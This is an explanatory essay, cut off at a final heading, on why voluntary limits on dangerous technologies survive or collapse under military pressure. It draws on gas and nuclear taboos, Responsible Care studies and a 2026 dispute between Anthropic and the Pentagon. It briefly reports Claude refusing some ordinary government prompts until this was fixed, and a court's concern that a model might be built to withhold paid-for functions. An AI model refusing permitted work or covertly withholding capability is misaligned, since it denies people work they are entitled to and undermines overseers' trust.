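# Why voluntary safety norms for dangerous technologies persist or collapse under military pressure

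## What voluntary safety norms are and how militaries put pressure on them

A voluntary safety norm is a limit that scientists, companies or states set on their own work with a dangerous technology when no law requires it. Biologists have agreed to postpone experiments they thought risky, and AI companies have barred customers from using their models to build weapons. Armed forces sometimes want what such a limit forbids. There are several competing explanations for why some limits have outlasted that demand while others have disappeared within a few years.

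The question matters in practice because AI developers are now making such commitments while selling to the military. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025) fell out with the AI company Anthropic over two limits on the use of its models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai treated the dispute as a test of whether developers can keep their ethical boundaries inside national security systems at all. A good answer would help developers decide where to put a limit so that it is hard to remove, and help everyone else decide how far to rely on a company's promise.

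A contract clause counts as a voluntary norm if no law made the supplier insist on it, even though a court can enforce the contract. Treaties are different because, although a state chooses whether to join one, international law binds it once it does.

### Rules against accidents and rules against uses

Some norms are meant to prevent accidents by having people contain a dangerous organism, test a system before release, or monitor it while it runs. Others rule out a purpose, such as weapons or surveillance, however carefully someone pursues it.

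A rule meant to prevent accidents can leave out war entirely. The standard example is the rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) that molecular biologists agreed on in 1975 at Asilomar in California. Sundaram (2023) recounts in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the biologists matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and kept biological warfare off the agenda. A weapons laboratory could follow containment rules like these fully, and would have good reason to, since its own staff would be the first to fall ill.

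Much of AI safety practice is similar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, testing their alignment, and monitoring them once staff start using them. A developer could do all of this well and then sell the model to an air force. Rules about such a sale appear in a different kind of document. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, forbids customers from designing weapons or tracking people without their consent, and it lists "battlefield management" among the banned forms of tracking.

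The two kinds mix when a company bans a use because the technology is not yet good enough for it. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude, the company's model, could not yet do it reliably. That reason for a ban weakens as the model improves. Shoker concludes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that commitments AI companies make today may change tomorrow, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. Amodei also objected to mass surveillance of Americans, partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, a concern that grows as models improve.

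### Forms of military pressure

Pressure here means anything a military does that makes a limit harder to keep, whether or not anyone intends it as a threat.

- Purchase: in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).
- Secrecy: when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.
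- Compulsion, the use of legal power to make a supplier deliver: in February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the government put its own orders first.
- Punishment: Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of defence work.
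- Development in the state's own laboratories: the US government built the atomic bomb in laboratories that it set up for the purpose during the Second World War, so no company's terms of sale stood in its way.

Purchase looks like the mildest of these pressures but may well have the greatest effect. In contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, all four companies agreed not only to supply software but also to share information with the Pentagon, advise it on strategy and join its tabletop exercises. A later amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands. Once a company has staff with security clearances, steady revenue and working relationships within the military, it has more to lose by refusing the next request than it had before the first one. Secrecy adds to this pressure. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended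 contract, so outsiders cannot tell what oversight the company has.

To compel a supplier, a government has to treat it as essential to national security, but to blacklist the same supplier, it has to treat it as a danger. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge in Anthropic's case emphasized this contradiction, since the Pentagon had proposed compelling the company only days before blacklisting it. The two threats still work in combination, because the supplier cannot escape pressure either by being indispensable or by walking away.

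### What can happen to a norm

Six outcomes cover the cases. They differ in who acts and in whether the text of the norm survives.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds | People who could cross the limit keep to it | Biologists observed a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974–75, as far as anyone can know (Sundaram) |
| Becomes law | A state or group of states makes the limit binding | The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty against them in 1972 |
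| Reinterpreted | The words stay and people take them to permit more | US officials read "peaceful" use of space as "non-aggressive", which leaves room for military satellites |
| Bypassed | The norm stays and the forbidden work goes on where it does not reach | A military buys from a substitute supplier that does not impose the limit |
| Formally dropped | Whoever set the norm withdraws it | OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 (The Intercept) |
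| Broken | Someone inside the norm's reach does what it forbids | CIA officers kept a store of shellfish toxin after President Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed |

A company can keep to a norm while the military bypasses it by changing suppliers. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon took its work elsewhere. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move to other suppliers on classified systems was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is a bypass only if the new suppliers allow what Anthropic forbade, and OpenAI says it has the same two red lines. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, safety commitments across the whole industry lose credibility if a rival undercuts a company that refuses.

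Four treaties show what it looks like when a limit on weapons does become law:

- The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage.
- The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes.
- The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, with no inspectorate to check.
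- The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons altogether, requires states to destroy the ones they have, and sends inspectors.

### Where an AI developer's limits sit, and who can change them

An AI company can put a limit such as "no autonomous weapons" in its public principles, its contracts, its safety framework, or the model and the filters around it. Who can remove the limit depends on where the company put it.

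A company's leadership can rewrite its public principles whenever it likes. Google did so in 2025, when it withdrew its pledge to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. Abandoning such principles causes a company some embarrassment but usually has no other consequences.

Usage limits, the supplier's rules on what a customer may do with its product, appear in a general policy and in negotiated contracts. The company can change the general policy on its own. A contract needs both parties' agreement, which protects the supplier from a quiet rewrite but gives a large customer an opening to ask for exceptions. Anthropic has allowed exceptions since 2024, when *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced them for selected agencies. By January 2026, according to the California court's order, the terms for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign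 intelligence but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The order describes even these bans as "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

An "any lawful use" clause lets a government use a product for everything the law allows, so whoever writes the law controls the limit. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include one. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog essay that drew on readers versed in national security law, objects that the Department can change many of the relevant rules itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes do not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The passage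 on testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date. But the contract bars the model from independently directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", without giving a date. OpenAI's public red line on autonomous weapons does not include that condition.

Behaviour trained into the model is harder for a customer to argue away. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts, without anyone enforcing a contract, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The developer decides what behaviour to train. Anthropic describes the character it wants for Claude in a constitution, which it continues to revise. It wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.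 The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not said who must approve a change.

Control of a model after delivery depends on whose computers it runs on. Anthropic's models for national security customers run on systems where the company cannot alter them or shut them down, and their one monitoring filter cannot block anything. OpenAI says it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps full control of its "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) that it can update at any time. If that is right, OpenAI has a way to enforce its rules that Anthropic lacked.

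The limit that a supplier can best enforce is also the one that most alarms military buyers. Two of the documents released to The Intercept contain a request that OpenAI's model refuse less often, though OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that these were drafts and that the final contract has no such term. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to withhold functions the military thought it had paid for, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The California judge, ruling on the other designation a month earlier, had found no basis for expecting sabotage.

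Safety frameworks are an AI developer's published commitments on testing, safeguards and when to delay or stop. They consist mostly of accident rules. The company that must follow a framework can also change it, including its thresholds, usually through its board. These changes are frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, first appeared in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. When Anthropic adopted the policy, it required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the model adding little to existing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began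 rewriting its framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. The rewrite might tighten the rules or loosen them.

### How much a handful of cases can prove

There are too few famous cases to estimate the probability that AI safety norms will hold by counting how many earlier norms did. Four factors might explain the outcomes: how useful the weapon is, how much stigma (shame or political damage) attaches to it, what institutions support the norm, and how much bargaining power the supplier has. Even if each factor is simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, which is more than the number of well-documented cases in chemistry, biology, space and AI put together.

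The cases are not a fair sample either. People remember Asilomar because scientists hailed it as a success. Norms that were quietly abandoned after one phone call from a defence ministry left historians little evidence, and if a secret programme broke a norm, outsiders will think the norm held. The cases are also not independent. AI researchers went to Asilomar in 2017 to draw up their own principles, and Sundaram suggests that they were deliberately imitating the biologists of 1975.

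A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something always happens. If one company turned down its own government and stayed in business, then refusal does not always put a company out of business. A case can also show why officials gave way or did not, if memos, contracts or court filings record the reasons they gave at the time.

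## Two explanations that look at the military: usefulness and stigma

Armed forces may leave a weapon unused because it would do them more harm than good, or because using it has become shameful. Political scientists have debated these two explanations since the 1990s, mainly for poison gas and nuclear weapons. Both explain what states do with weapons they could have, so neither directly covers a company's terms of sale. But they predict how strongly a military will want to remove a limit, whoever set it.

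### Giving up what is not worth having

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties, to find out why a few worked. They conclude that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible. States find a limit desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel wounds, civilian deaths and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether forces can keep to it during a war, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to agree.

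Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because they give a decisive advantage. Most states have given up gas, which gives a smaller advantage. The threat of gas still forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Scharre and Lamberth accept that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered. In their view, most states think the advantage does not outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation with gas. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholars whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth adapted, also put effectiveness first.

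A successful limit may take little military capability away from armies. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, for example, still lets them dazzle an enemy temporarily, which has much the same effect on the battlefield.

On this view, fear of reprisal keeps a limit in place once a war starts. Scharre and Lamberth write that "it is not international opprobrium that restrains militaries in the heat of war". In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany killed people with gas on a huge scale but never used it against a power that could answer in kind. Whether a limit was legally binding seems to have made little or no difference.

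Realists, who hold that states act on power and material interest because no authority stands above them, go further. John Mearsheimer argued in "The False Promise of International Institutions" that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and do little on their own to change how states behave. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, cites Mearsheimer for the main rival to her own explanation of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. For a realist, a norm against using a weapon describes what powerful states already found to be in their interest. From the late 1950s the United States had to fear a Soviet nuclear reply. Before that, realists argue, no crisis put its vital interests at stake. On this view, the taboo has hardly been tested, because it has never had to restrain a leader with everything to lose.

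The great strength of this view is that it assumes only that states want to survive and win. It also explains why the victims of gas have so often been people who could not retaliate with it.

### How a weapon becomes unthinkable

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that governments feared retaliation and ask why they feared it so selectively. In the Second World War, states firebombed cities and attacked civilian shipping with submarines, even though both were also terrible and also invited retaliation. If fear of retaliation kept states from using gas but not from firebombing, something had already set gas apart.

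Richard Price used a method called genealogy, which comes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how people came to hold a moral rule, including the role of accidents, rather than assuming that the rule follows from the nature of what it forbids.

Chance played a large part in the history of the gas ban. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet, and the delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban mattered much. Armies broke it in the First World War. Afterwards the chemical industry and the lobby for gas warfare, especially in the United States and Britain, wildly exaggerated what gas could do, to win tariffs and save the armies' gas departments. Opponents of gas made the same claims, so hardly anyone disputed them. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee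 of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on its first use anyway. The other delegates went along because the ban seemed to repeat older ones and would not stop anyone preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

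Price concludes that without the 1899 declaration the later agreements would probably have failed. Gas was also easier to defend against than other new weapons, so its physical properties do not explain why people singled it out. A defender of the usefulness explanation can reply that the delegates agreed readily because they were giving up little. Price's genealogy does not really rule that out, but it does show that the ban outlasted the reasons people accepted it.

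Price judges how strong the stigma became by comparing what people have said in defence of gas. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed could argue that blinding an enemy with gas for an hour or so was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel. In the 1980s Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, interpreted a large gas attack in Syria similarly. Both sides denied using gas, which suggests that both expected an admission to hurt them. Scharre and Lamberth treat Syria as an example of what a ruler does when nobody can retaliate. The two readings are compatible, because the Syrian government expected the stigma to do it some harm and used gas anyway.

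The stigma has also protected some people better than others. The 1899 ban applied only in wars between its signatories, which saw themselves as the civilised states. After gassing Ethiopians in 1935–36, Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank among civilised nations. This evidence is awkward for both camps because the people the stigma failed to protect often had no gas of their own.

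Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the second view, since governments have obvious reasons to fear them. Tannenwald therefore focuses on wars in which the other side could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead for about a decade after 1945, but did not use the bomb in Korea. It did not use it in Vietnam either, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using it. Tannenwald's 2007 book of the same title opens with the Gulf War of 1991. A small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians, and Iraq could not have retaliated with one. One senior official reportedly explained why the United States did not use nuclear weapons by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

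The stigma seems to have worked even on people who did not share it. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any others. But when they discussed how to end the Korean War in the spring of 1953, public opinion worried them more than any material obstacle did, according to Price and Tannenwald. This case is evidence against the realist idea that a norm serves the strongest states, as is Tannenwald's observation that protest movements did much to build the nuclear taboo while the US government resisted it.

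A taboo in this sense is a shared belief about what people must not do, and Tannenwald distinguishes three effects. It can restrain someone who would otherwise act. It can shape the categories people use, such as "conventional" weapons and "weapons of mass destruction", and what they expect of a civilised state. It can also make whatever falls outside the forbidden category look more acceptable. In the Gulf War, for example, the US-led coalition used fuel-air explosives. Officials compared their blast to that of a small nuclear weapon, but using them drew much less condemnation than a nuclear strike would have.

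Tannenwald claims only that the restraint since 1945 cannot be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. Survey experiments have since cast doubt on the taboo's strength, at least among the public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India, using scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a buried weapons laboratory. Between 37 and 54 percent of participants supported a nuclear strike, Schwartz reported in Lawfare, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so participants had little reason to fear retaliation.

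A president deciding whether to order a strike may feel a restraint that people answering a survey do not. But the evidence from 1953 is about a president who was worried about the public, so that restraint is weaker than it was if voters no longer object much. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports on experiments that began in 2019, found no general human attitude to using nuclear weapons. Attitudes depended heavily on the situation and the person, so the strength of a taboo may change with whoever holds office.

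### Which arguments wear a norm down

If shame helps keep a limit in place, it matters what weakens that shame. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that whether public disputes over a norm are a sign of decay depends on what the disputes are about. People who dispute a norm's application still accept the norm, but disagree over whether it covers the case at hand or what it requires there. Disputing its validity means denying that it should bind anyone.

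Disputes over the responsibility to protect have mostly been about how to apply it. Under this principle, which UN members adopted in 2005, other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. After a cyclone hit Myanmar and the ruling junta refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for applying the principle there. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made it clearer that the principle doesn't cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for mass harm. In the case of whaling, the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. But the argument later moved from how the ban applied to whether there should be one, and the norm weakened.

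On this account, a norm is eroding when violations become common and people stop calling them violations. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on six norms and found that they tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims. Norms stayed robust when disputes were only about how to apply them and did not become permanent. In the four modern cases, disputes over application turned into attacks on the norm's core claims when states thought that international institutions followed unfair procedures. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered, which gives realists some support.

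Even so, other states do not always follow a powerful challenger. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff found in *Contestation from Within* (2024) that the US challenge to the ban on torture did not spread to the rest of human rights law, whereas African governments' challenge to the duty to prosecute international crimes did spread.

Disputes over application can still do harm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann themselves say that such disputes can narrow a norm as well as widen it. The United States made an argument of this kind when it read "peaceful" use of space as "non-aggressive" use. After such a dispute, a norm can keep its authority but forbid much less than before. Precise prohibitions are harder to narrow this way than vague ones.

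### Illustration: when the two explanations give different answers

A simple formula shows why most historical cases cannot settle the argument. Suppose that a state breaks a norm if

B − r·L − S > 0

where B is the military gain from breaking it, r is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss that retaliation would cause, and S is the cost of stigma. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let B = 10 and L = 15. If retaliation is very likely, with r = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. This exceeds the gain, so the state holds back even if S = 0. An observer can't infer anything about stigma from this restraint, because fear of retaliation is enough to explain it. If r = 0.3, the expected loss is only 4.5, and breaking the norm would leave the state 5.5 better off before counting stigma. It then holds back only if S is at least 5.5. With these values, fear of retaliation alone is not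 enough when r is below two-thirds.

So only cases where the weapon is useful and there is little fear of retaliation can distinguish the two views. If B were 4, an expected loss of 4.5 would restrain the state even without stigma. With r = 0.3, a breach shows that S was below 5.5, not that stigma was absent. This fits the Syrian case, where a stigma existed but was too weak.

Real cases are messier in two ways. First, the formula leaves out other reasons for restraint. A government may hold back because it has few bombs, because it does not want to set a precedent, or because its army never prepared. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, for instance, traced restraint over gas to the kind of war that armies had planned to fight. If S is whatever remains after subtracting fear from gain, it will include all of these reasons. Records of what officials said to each other are therefore better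 evidence than the fact that they held back.

The other difficulty is that the four quantities affect one another. Price and Tannenwald argue that the disrepute of gas kept armies from adopting it as a standard weapon, which would make B smaller. Treating gas as a special threshold also made armies expect a worse reaction if they crossed it. Stigma may therefore have contributed to restraint even where fear appears to explain all of it. But a weapon may also acquire a stigma partly because it offers no decisive advantage, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. A test on cases with little fear can therefore show that stigma sometimes matters, but not how much it contributes to restraint elsewhere.

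### What each view predicts for AI

Artificial intelligence is close to a worst case for restraint under the usefulness explanation. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, because it can help with maintenance, image analysis and faster decisions as well as with weapons. They expect a ban on all military AI to fail, since "no AI" is less clear than "no gas". They suggest that such a ban would be like militaries in the late nineteenth century promising to fight without anything industry had made.

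In 2022 they could still write that nobody knew how useful AI would be in war. They also thought that a new technology could be easier to ban before armed forces depended on it. By 2026 the Pentagon was running commercial models on classified systems, so much of that advantage has gone.

Fear of retaliation also gives a state little reason to follow the norm. In the formula, r·L should include only the losses a state brings on itself by breaking the norm. If a rival will use AI for planning and intelligence whatever the state does, the state avoids no loss by holding back.

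The first view still allows for narrow limits where AI adds little or frightens the armed forces themselves. They might plausibly fear its effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence, for example. On this view, limits based on a model's unreliability, like Amodei's on lethal autonomous warfare, are temporary because B rises as the model improves.

Partial rules also have a discouraging history. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a weapon have mostly held, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. An AI company that sells its model to a military but forbids two uses has written a partial rule. However, Scharre and Lamberth think rules for new technologies last longer when they name a purpose instead of a technical detail, which favours "no mass surveillance" over a limit on some feature of the software.

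The stigma view predicts much the same weakness for the near future. Governments that used gas denied it, whereas the Pentagon openly demanded to be allowed any lawful use of AI, which suggests that it expected little shame. The two views differ more about what could change. The Hague delegates banned gas shells before anyone had made them, and Eisenhower felt constrained by a taboo that he wanted to get rid of. A stigma could therefore attach to some uses of AI even if they turn out to be valuable. "AI" is probably too broad a category for that, but machines that choose and kill people with no human decision might be a narrow enough one. If so, Tannenwald's third effect would be a danger, because systems in which an officer quickly approves each target that a machine has picked could come to look respectable by comparison.

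The demand for any lawful use is the more corrosive of the two kinds of challenge that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish. It is a challenge to a supplier's right to set such limits at all, rather than a dispute over whether a particular drone counts as autonomous. However, they studied norms that states had accepted among themselves, and the Pentagon may never have accepted that a supplier's rules should bind it. If so, there was less of a shared norm to erode than the companies hoped.

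Mass surveillance of a government's own population may be the clearest test of the two explanations. It is useful to the government, and no foreign enemy can deter it by threatening to do the same, so r is close to zero. The usefulness explanation predicts that officials will go ahead unless law or a practical obstacle stops them. The stigma explanation allows that revulsion, either the public's or their own, could also stop them. But the public can react only to programmes it knows about, and much of this work is classified. In secret programmes, stigma can restrain only officials who themselves find the practice unthinkable or who expect a leak.

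## Two explanations that look at the supplier: institutions and bargaining power

Officials who feel no shame about a practice still need the means to carry it out, and a supplier can refuse to sell those means. On the institutional view, suppliers keep a pledge to refuse when law, inspection and commercial interest support it. On the bargaining view, the outcome depends more on whether the state can get the product elsewhere or force the supplier to deliver it.

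Most of the statistical evidence on the institutional view comes from studies of pollution, because economists can compare thousands of factories and there is no similarly large sample for weapons. But governments wanted those factories to show more restraint, whereas a military customer usually wants its supplier to show less.

### Promises made to head off a law

An industry that expects a new law may write its own rules first, hoping that legislators will then leave it alone. Political scientists call this self-regulation "in the shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to legislate or give orders. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes a widespread assumption that industries regulate themselves satisfactorily only when threatened with state intervention.

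In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) tested the idea on environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. But once their promises had prevented legislation, the threat weakened, and firms had less to fear if they fell short. How well they then performed depended on market incentives, which differed between the two industries.

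So the threat of legislation weakens after an industry makes its promise and is weakest when the industry has to keep it. A norm against military use has a further problem, because the state that could threaten a law also wants to buy the product. Legislators might still threaten to ban domestic AI surveillance, for example, but they would probably have to overrule their own security agencies.

### What a firm gets for keeping its word

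A firm may find restraint worthwhile even without a law if somebody rewards it. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains how this can work using the economic theory of clubs. A club good, such as a golf course, is something that many people can enjoy at once but that its owner can close to outsiders. Clean air is not a club good, because nobody can stop people who haven't paid from breathing it, so a firm that cleans up can't charge for the benefit. A voluntary programme rewards the firm with a club good, a label that members can use to show customers, investors and regulators that they pollute less.

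A club has standards, which members must meet, and "swords", which are outside audits, published results and penalties. Strict standards make the label more valuable but attract fewer members. Without swords, firms can join for the reputation and change nothing, and if enough do, the label loses its value for everyone.

Regulators can add to the reward. Potoski and Prakash cite work by Innes and Sam on 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency had promised members no special treatment, yet its inspection rate fell by 6.6 percent for members and rose by 8 percent for other firms.

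Whoever runs a club can also quietly weaken its rules and keep benefiting from its reputation for a while. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies: giving outsiders a say over changes, requiring a supermajority, and having another body certify the club. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weak form of the first. But most AI usage limits are one company's own declarations rather than club rules, and Potoski and Prakash consider such declarations less credible because a single firm can change its policy more easily than a club can.

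Club theory implies that a military customer could be a serious threat to a norm. Many people each give a firm a small reward for restraint, and a defence ministry may be able to offer the firm more than all of them combined to abandon it. If the work is classified, those people also can't tell whether the firm is still showing restraint.

### Whether members of Responsible Care improved

The best-known test of a voluntary programme without enforcement concerns Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but set no targets.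 Firms assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They took each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals from an EPA register and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release that year. They mainly measured a firm's improvement by how far its facilities' releases fell, relative to that benchmark, from one year to the next.

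Members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test had little statistical power because it depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

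Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have cited the industry's progress. But members cut their emissions no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised a different objection. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from other firms in ways that also affect pollution. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted a plant's membership partly from conditions at the same firm's other plants, such as stricter pollution rules there. Those conditions affect whether the firm joins but should not directly affect the plant's own pollution. The programme looked worse under this method, and in the published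 version membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants.

King and Lenox suspected that clubs need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Their contrasting example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But there were also fewer nuclear companies, and they competed less, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

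In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Responsible Care official responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 Responsible Care required every member to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

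Results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that US facilities that joined the programme spent less time violating government regulations and released fewer toxic pollutants. Their related article, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, based the finding about regulations on some 3,700 facilities. ISO 14001 also relies on outside certification, so audits alone do not explain why one programme seems to have worked and the other did not. The consequences of failing an audit may matter more.

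### A model in which breaking a promise is costly

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study promises between competing AI developers. In the model, two developers race for a large prize, B, over about W rounds. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed, s. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and developers of equal speed share it. A developer that skips precautions has a probability p_r of losing everything it has gained in a disaster.

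Suppose s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.5. The table shows one developer's expected gain per round as a fraction of B/W, leaving out the small costs and income along the way.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes precautions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Skips precautions | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, getting 0.75 instead of 0.5 if the rival is careful and 0.375 instead of 0 if the rival skips them too. But if both skip, each gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both were careful. Han and colleagues find this conflict between individual and shared interest when the risk, p_r, lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which is between 0.33 and 0.78 for s = 1.5. Above that range, developers learn to take precautions without any promise, and below it both do better by skipping them.

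Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other that they will be careful. A promise binds only if both make it, and the penalty for breaking it is a loss of speed. For example, a penalty of 1 cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Either the other developer imposes the penalty and loses some speed itself, or an outside institution imposes it.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy whichever strategies did best. Over the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to promise, keep the promise if the rival also made one, and punish cheating. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers promised and then cheated. Penalties from an institution worked about as well as penalties from rivals, though small ones worked less well.

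These results depend on someone noticing a breach and being able to punish it. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' own gains and losses, so a disaster that kills bystanders matters in the model only because the developer loses its prize. The model has no military customer. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits, which in the model would mean slowing down the careful developer and making it even more attractive to skip precautions.

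### When one refusal is not enough

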